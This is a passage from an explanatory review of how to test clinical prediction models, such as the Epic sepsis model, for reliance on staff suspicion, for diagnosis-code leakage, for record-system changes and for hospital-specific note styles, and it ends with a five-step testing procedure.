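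The researchers also considered how much information the records contained. The median number of clinical orders was 22 at the first sign of suspicion and 79 when patients met the sepsis criteria. Across five groups of sepsis cases, divided by number of orders, the Epic model always did worse at the earlier cut-off. The gap between the two cut-offs narrowed as the number of orders rose, which suggests that a shortage of data caused some of the drop.

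The AUC also varied with the type of order. It was 0.49 before the first order for a lactate test or blood culture, and 0.55 before the first order for antibiotics or fluids. Kamran and colleagues think this suggests that the model benefited from doctors' intuition when they ordered tests. They acknowledge that staff tended to order tests before treatments, which would make prediction harder at the earlier cut-off anyway.

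The fall from 0.87 to 0.47 is therefore weaker evidence that version 1 relied on suspicion than it appears to be. It better supports the conclusion that version 1 gave no useful early warning at this hospital, because that conclusion doesn't depend on why the score fell.

### Warning times and effects on patients

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined how early the alerts came. Among 145,885 visits to two hospitals in Houston, Texas, 2,253 involved both sepsis and an alert from version 1 of the model. The median warning time was 0 minutes, with half the alerts coming before the onset of sepsis and half after it.

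The paper says the median covers only visits in which the alert came first, but a median of 0 fits the whole group better, since half its alerts were late.

In patients for whom staff had ordered a blood culture and antibiotics, the researchers timed the warning against a rise in an organ failure score rather than against those orders. If staff in Houston usually acted before patients met the criteria, as staff in Michigan did, the typical alert came after staff suspected sepsis. Some of the delay may not be due to the model, because the alert appeared only when somebody opened the patient's chart.

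Epic has defended the model. A spokesperson said that several organisations had studied it in other workflows and published positive effects on patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. One study found 44% lower odds of dying in hospital from sepsis after alerts began. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) warn in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that this study compared before-and-after periods and identified patients by billing codes. Greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to record milder cases, which would lower the death rate by itself.

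An alert that relies on staff suspicion could still help, for instance by reminding a busy ward to complete a treatment that someone had started. A high AUC would not demonstrate this benefit, so a hospital would have to test for it by measuring deaths or delays in treatment.

### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, all of which had first tuned the model to local data.

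The researchers calculated the AUC with two cut-offs. One was the time a patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. The other was the time of the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test, or a culture of blood or another body fluid, if that came earlier. The last column scores each prediction separately, by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours.

| Health system | Before sepsis criteria | Before staff acted | Each prediction |
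|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Moving the cut-off to the first staff order lowered the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.03. Version 2 therefore seems to depend little on information that arrives after those orders. It also did better than version 1 at every site, both before patients met the sepsis criteria and before staff acted.

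However, the label depends on staff decisions. The study's definition of sepsis requires both a culture and antibiotics, so staff eventually suspected an infection in every patient counted as having sepsis. Patients whose sepsis staff never recognised were counted as not having it. A model trained on this label partly learns which patients staff will treat. The cut-off can show that the model identifies these patients early, but not that it would find patients staff would otherwise miss. To test that, doctors would need to review a sample of records that included untreated patients.

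Some signs of suspicion may also come before the three orders. Epic recommends ignoring scores from the first hour unless a complete blood count result is available. The decision to order this common test can be informative too. In Prasad and colleagues' training group, 11% of patients without sepsis had no white blood cell count, part of this test, compared with fewer than 1% of those with sepsis. A cut-off at antibiotics, lactate or cultures does not remove this cue.

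Staff also saw the alerts during the study, so an alert may have prompted the culture and antibiotics that then confirmed it. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but note that the rate of sepsis did not change after version 2 was introduced and that all four systems had already used alerts from version 1.

The differences between the sites probably have several causes. Patients without sepsis typically stayed about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth, compared with 17 hours at Michigan and 24 in Oregon. A shorter stay leaves fewer chances for a falsely high score. Patients with sepsis may also have been easier to tell apart from those without it at Emory and MetroHealth. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the Epic model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common.

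### When the cut-off changes almost nothing

Dutta and colleagues applied the cut-off test to a locally trained version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States. They ran the model silently on 198,494 visits, so its scores could not influence staff. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, it had an AUC of 0.89 overall and did no worse when they counted only scores up to the first blood culture or antibiotic order. They conclude that performance was not significantly lower before staff recognised sepsis.

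This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the extra cut-off probably removed very few predictions. Their version of Sepsis-3 already defined the onset of sepsis as the time of the first culture or antibiotics, and the standard evaluation also stopped at that time.

Stopping at the first lactate order lowered the AUC to 0.75, but a measure that summarises how often high scores are correct rose from 0.24 to 0.38. That measure tends to rise when ill patients make up a larger share of the test set. One possible explanation is that the analysis kept only patients who had a lactate test. The model would then have had to identify the ill patients among those staff already considered ill enough to test, which is harder than identifying them among everyone in the hospital. The drop in AUC is therefore a warning sign, but it may not measure how much the model relies on staff suspicion.

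A tester who uses this method should report how many predictions and patients each cut-off removes. If a cut-off removes almost none, an unchanged score isn't evidence that the model predicts illness rather than staff suspicion. If it removes mainly healthy patients, the score may fall only because the remaining patients are harder to tell apart.

### Why the Tufts figures differ

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 on 31,951 hospital visits in the Boston area, in a preprint called *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Unlike the two studies above, theirs used the general version, without local training. The AUC was 0.86 per patient but 0.62 per prediction.

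For each visit, the per-patient figure uses only the highest score, taken from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and from the whole visit for everyone else. It therefore ignores false alarms that occurred before those eight hours in patients with sepsis. Patients without sepsis had a median stay of only 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alarm.

For the per-prediction figure, the researchers tested the model every hour, starting two hours after admission. Each time, they took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. They averaged the hourly AUCs, giving more weight to hours with more patients.

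Suppose a patient develops sepsis at hour 30 and the score rises only at hour 28. The per-patient analysis counts the high score in the model's favour. The per-prediction analysis also includes the low scores from hours 22 to 27, when sepsis was less than nine hours away. It also compares patients still in hospital at the same hour, after many of the healthiest have gone home.

The difference matters to staff, who have to respond to individual alerts. At the threshold the researchers used, there were about six false alerts for every true one in the per-patient analysis and 24 in the per-prediction analysis. When they simulated silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct.

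The fall from 0.86 to 0.62 does not show that version 2 relies on staff suspicion. Both analyses stopped at the onset of sepsis rather than at the first staff order, so either figure could include predictions made after a doctor had acted. The four-centre study is more relevant because its cut-off came before staff acted, but it used each patient's highest score and so shares some of the problems of the per-patient figure.

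A hospital could combine the two approaches. At each hour after arrival, it would test whether the latest score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, using only patients for whom staff had not yet ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test. Each comparison would then be between patients who had been in hospital for the same time and had none of the orders that suggest staff suspect sepsis. Running a measurement-pattern baseline on the same patients would show whether earlier staff decisions, such as ordering a blood count, still predicted sepsis.

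## Testing for dependence on diagnosis codes and note-writing habits

The diagnosis codes and written notes in patient records vary with local habits as well as with the patient's condition. Codes create an extra problem because staff often add them after the event a model is supposed to predict.

### How a diagnosis gets its code

Hospitals commonly record diagnoses with the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a standard list that gives each condition a code. They use these codes for billing. In MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital, trained professionals assign the codes after the patient has left, based on the doctors' signed notes. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, point out that codes can change during a stay and become final only after discharge.

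Two hospitals can code the same patient differently. Suppose a patient has pneumonia, low blood pressure and failing kidneys. If the doctor at Hospital A writes "sepsis", the coder can record sepsis, pneumonia and kidney injury. If the doctor at Hospital B describes the same findings without using that word, the coder may record only pneumonia. A model trained at A could learn that pneumonia without a sepsis code is mild, and then underestimate the risk to patients like this one at B.

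Even a missing diagnosis can help a model predict an outcome. *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations* (2017) examined a model that predicted whether a hospital would admit a patient. The largest group of patients whose predictions shared an explanation was 2,619 people with the diagnosis "Unspecified". The hospital had admitted about 80% of them, because an old policy let doctors leave out the diagnosis if they admitted the patient. A hospital without that policy would not have this link between missing diagnoses and admission.

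Sparse records can also make very sick patients look healthy. In *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* (2011), Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues sorted 18,715 apparent pneumonia cases at a New York hospital into five classes of severity. The mildest class had almost twice the death rate of the next mildest, partly because some patients had died in the emergency department before staff could document their symptoms. Requiring a pneumonia code and, for inpatients, a discharge summary brought the death rates close to those of a trusted earlier study. But these requirements left only 1,935 cases and excluded patients who died soon after arrival.

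### Codes that reveal the outcome

Ramadan and colleagues tested how well codes alone "predict" death in hospital. They used 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, 2.0% of which ended in death, and tested the models on later admissions. A logistic regression given only the codes from the same admission reached an AUC of 0.976. Two other types of model reached 0.971 and 0.973.

The most influential codes explain much of this success. In the logistic regression, the code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, the code for brain death by 113 and the code for palliative care by 98. A doctor cannot use these codes for an early warning, because they describe the death itself or events shortly before it. A code for superficial injury to the cornea was among the 20 most important in another model. Ramadan and colleagues suggest this is because staff take the time to record such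 minor problems when a patient is stable.

The study doesn't show how much of the 0.976 comes from hindsight. Some codes describe chronic conditions, such as diabetes, that doctors probably knew about from earlier visits. Comparing the model with one that used only codes from previous admissions would have helped to separate the effect of hindsight from that of information doctors already had.

Ramadan and colleagues also reviewed 100 published prediction models built on MIMIC data, chosen from the most cited per year. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome of the current admission, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used diagnosis codes from that same admission. MIMIC's documentation warns against this. The mistake is common in MIMIC research, but the count doesn't measure how much it inflated each model's score or how common it is elsewhere.

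Testing on old records, whether from the same hospital or another, cannot expose the mistake, because those records also include codes assigned after discharge. The model fails only when staff use it on patients who are still in hospital and have no final codes.

One proposed solution is the present-on-admission flag, which marks conditions the patient had on arrival. *Using structured pathology data to predict hospital-wide mortality at admission* used the flag to select codes for a model, and recommended excluding codes for palliative care and do-not-resuscitate orders. Ramadan and colleagues object that coders add the flag only after they have assigned the codes. If doctors discover a tumour on the fifth day, for example, the coder can correctly mark it as present on admission, although nobody knew about it then. The flag therefore doesn't show when the information became available, which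 a tester needs to know.

Other fields can leak the outcome too. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) describes an audit of a model that used data from the first 48 hours in intensive care to predict death. The researchers excluded diagnosis codes because the codes had no timestamps. They then found that an earlier version of the model had received the total length of the stay, which nobody knows until discharge. Longer stays were associated with death, so they removed this input and replaced all their earlier results.

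Diagnosis codes can also distort the labels. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies for Multimodal Chest X-Ray* (2026) reconstructs how another group derived eight disease labels for about 29,000 chest X-rays. Each patient's labels came from the codes for the last admission listed in the file, so only 36.0% of the X-rays had labels from their own admission, and 32.0% had labels from a later one. The keyword search used to create the labels also counted codes for family history and vaccination as disease. A model that scores well on such labels may be predicting something about the patient's other hospital visits.

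### When a hospital changes its record system

When a hospital changes its software, testers get a natural experiment, because the codes change overnight while the patients stay much the same. The Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC data replaced its intensive care record system in 2008. The code for heart rate, for example, changed from 211 to 220045.

In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) used 21,877 intensive care stays to test models that predicted death in intensive care from the first 24 hours of data. For each year from 2003, the researchers trained models on all earlier years and tested them on that year. They did this once with 181 raw measurement codes and once after experts had grouped the codes into 68 clinical concepts, such as heart rate or blood glucose.

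The table shows the average AUC over the test years and the largest fall from the first test year to any later one. The last two models are neural networks for data that change over time.

| Model | Raw codes, average | Raw codes, largest fall | Grouped, average | Grouped, largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
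| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.07 |

With raw codes, performance fell sharply after the 2008 change, and most of the models did not recover quickly even when Nestor and colleagues added newer data each year. Grouping the codes reduced the fall for every model and raised the average AUC. A random split would have hidden most of the problem. When the researchers mixed all the years together, the random forest had an AUC of 0.82 with raw codes, but it averaged only 0.76 when tested on future years. With grouped codes, the two figures were 0.86 and 0.85.

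This is evidence that the model depends on the record system, but not necessarily that it learned a shortcut. Heart rate is a legitimate signal, and a model that receives it only as code 211 loses that signal when the code disappears. Grouping restores the signal, but also removes some information about local practice, since finger-prick and laboratory glucose tests become the same variable. It doesn't remove the pattern of which tests staff ordered and when, which the measurement-pattern baseline examines.

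Automatic methods worked less well than the expert groups. Grouping codes by the medical terms in their names helped some models but not the random forest or LSTM, and compressing the raw data statistically gave worse results than using it uncompressed. The expert groups fit only this database, so another hospital would have to make its own.

Regrouping can also help when a country adopts a new version of ICD. *ICD-10 coding algorithms for defining comorbidities of acute myocardial infarction* grouped the codes of heart attack patients into nine accompanying conditions. Models built on ICD-9 and ICD-10 data predicted death about equally well, with AUCs between 0.81 and 0.83. But men had a lower risk of death than women in the ICD-9 models and a higher one in the ICD-10 models, so AUC can stay stable even when a variable's effect in the model changes.

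### Writing habits in clinical notes

Free text has no codes to regroup, but it contains several kinds of site artefact:

- **Templates.** Many notes begin as a form with fixed headings and standard sentences. If only the heart failure clinic uses a certain form, its headings predict heart failure.
- **Copied text.** Staff may paste part of yesterday's note into today's. A suspected diagnosis can then remain in the record for days, even after tests have ruled it out.
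- **Abbreviations.** A hospital's own acronym can identify it, and so predict any condition that is more common there.
- **Departmental style.** Palliative care specialists and emergency doctors write about different things in different ways, and they also see different patients.

The review *Clinical Text Data in Machine Learning* reports that the structure and style of notes can vary greatly between institutions, and that most of the studies it covered used only notes from their authors' own institutions. As with images, a model trained on notes pooled from several hospitals can use these differences as shortcuts.

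Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, call this problem *confounding by provenance*. They studied 4,405 social history sections, the parts of notes that cover matters such as work and drug use. The task was to detect mentions of drug abuse, which appeared in 41.1% of the 2,528 sections from the University of Washington and 19.8% of the 1,877 from MIMIC. Predicting from the institution alone would give an AUC of 0.62. The difference in rates probably reflects how researchers selected the notes, not how common drug abuse was in each place.

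Ding and colleagues trained models on samples in which 50% of the Washington notes and 20% of the MIMIC notes were positive. They then varied those shares in the test sets while keeping the overall share of positive notes and the mix of institutions the same as in training. Performance should stay about the same unless the model uses the institution to predict the label or one institution's notes are harder to classify.

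They also tried a correction called *backdoor adjustment*. The model receives the institution as an extra input during training, so it has less need to infer it from the wording. For a new note *x*, the model makes one prediction for each possible institution *z* and averages them:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Suppose a note would have a 60% probability of mentioning drug abuse if it came from Washington and 30% if it came from MIMIC. If each source supplied half the training notes, the adjusted probability is 45%, wherever the note came from.

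When more of the positive test notes came from MIMIC, the ordinary models got worse, and the adjusted models outperformed them by up to 0.06 on a measure of precision and recall with a maximum of 1. When more came from Washington, the adjusted models did worse than the ordinary ones by 0.01 to 0.02. A tester should therefore shift the link between a note's source and its label in both directions.

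### Reversing the link between institution and label

The strictest version of this test reverses the link completely. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) provides free software for it. In the paper's training data, about 20% of texts from one source and 80% from the other were positive. In the reversed test set, the shares were about 80% and 20%. In both sets, half the texts were positive and half came from each source, so only the link between source and label changed. A model that relied only on the source would be right for about 80% of texts before the reversal and 20% after it.

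Tan and colleagues ran the test on the social history notes, on notes from the first 48 hours of a hospital stay, and on hate speech from two sources. For the hospital notes, the label was whether the patient died in hospital, and the "source" was whether they were admitted through the emergency room or by a planned route such as a doctor's referral. The table shows each model's accuracy on the reversed test sets, for the group of texts where it did worst.

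| Training method | Drug abuse | Death in hospital | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Balanced by repeating rare cases | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Balanced by discarding common cases | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Adversarial | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.52 |

Balancing the training data so that the source no longer predicted the label gave the best average results of the 18 methods tested. The gain was small for drug abuse, perhaps because the notes often mention it explicitly, so the model can detect it without a shortcut. Predicting death from early notes is much harder, and even the balanced models reached only 0.47, so the shortcut doesn't explain all of the ordinary model's poor score.

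When the researchers trained the same model from five random starting points, its score on data like the training set was a poor predictor of its score on the reversed set. The strength of the link in the test data explained 86% to 97% of the variation in performance. A hospital could therefore test a model at several strengths of the link before using it, then monitor whether the link in incoming notes moves towards the strengths at which the model failed.

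A tester who copies this design should also report overall accuracy or AUC, because a score calculated only within each combination of source and label, such as positive notes from Washington, could miss the effect of the reversal. Changing the proportions doesn't systematically change a trained model's accuracy within any one combination.

### Do language models avoid the problem?

Language models learn from far more text than any hospital has, so they might depend less on one hospital's style. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* by training simple classifiers on representations from two language models, Sentence-BERT and Llama 2. They measured how steeply performance changed as the link between institution and label shifted, with 0 meaning no change. In one setting, the slope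 was 0.044 for Sentence-BERT and 0.024 for Llama 2. But Llama 2 was only slightly more stable than a classifier based only on which words appeared in the text. In another setting, the slope was 0.012 for Llama 2 and 0.016 for that classifier.

More recent work has tested whether an irrelevant detail changes a language model's answers. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, whether patients had each of 16 diseases, based on their hospital discharge summaries. They asked every question twice, changing only the patient's gender in the prompt. The share of answers that changed ranged from 9.7% to 53.5% depending on the disease, and was highest for hypertension.

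These figures may overstate the effect of gender. The summary stayed the same, so one of the two prompts could contradict it, and small language models can react to trivial changes in wording. Control edits that change the wording but not the gender would show how many answers change because of wording alone.

Outside medicine, *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) tested the effect of style more directly. The researchers linked questions about people's professions to one fixed question template and varied the strength of the link. As the link strengthened, the model answered fewer questions correctly, even about people it should have known. Templates in clinical notes could have a similar effect, but the notes are much longer and more varied than these questions.

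### A procedure for codes and notes

A tester can combine these methods in five steps:

1. **Check each field's timestamp.** The tester first fixes the moment of prediction, then keeps only information that the record system had already stored by then. Ramadan and colleagues recommend storage time because other timestamps can be misleading. A blood sample taken at 6:00, for instance, may have no result until 9:00. Fields without a reliable timestamp should go.
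2. **Remove or regroup the codes.** The tester trains one model without diagnosis codes, one with codes from earlier admissions, and one with all codes. If only the last does well, its score probably depends on hindsight. Where codes are legitimate inputs, the tester groups them by clinical meaning and checks whether replacing a code with another hospital's equivalent changes the output.
3. **Swap the style and keep the facts.** A language model can rewrite notes from Hospital A in the style of Hospital B and the reverse, much as *UNMASK* removed single patterns from texts. Clinicians should check that the diagnoses, results, doses and negations are unchanged. For the control edit, the language model rewrites each note in its own hospital's style.
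4. **Reverse the link between institution and label.** The tester draws test sets with the link at several strengths and in both directions. This needs enough ill and healthy patients from each institution.
5. **Test across a change of system.** The tester trains on records from before the change and tests on records from after it. As with external sites, a comparison with a model trained on the newer records helps to explain any fall. The public version of MIMIC hides the true dates, but Nestor and colleagues note that the data still reveal which of the two record systems each stay used, so outside researchers can run this test too.
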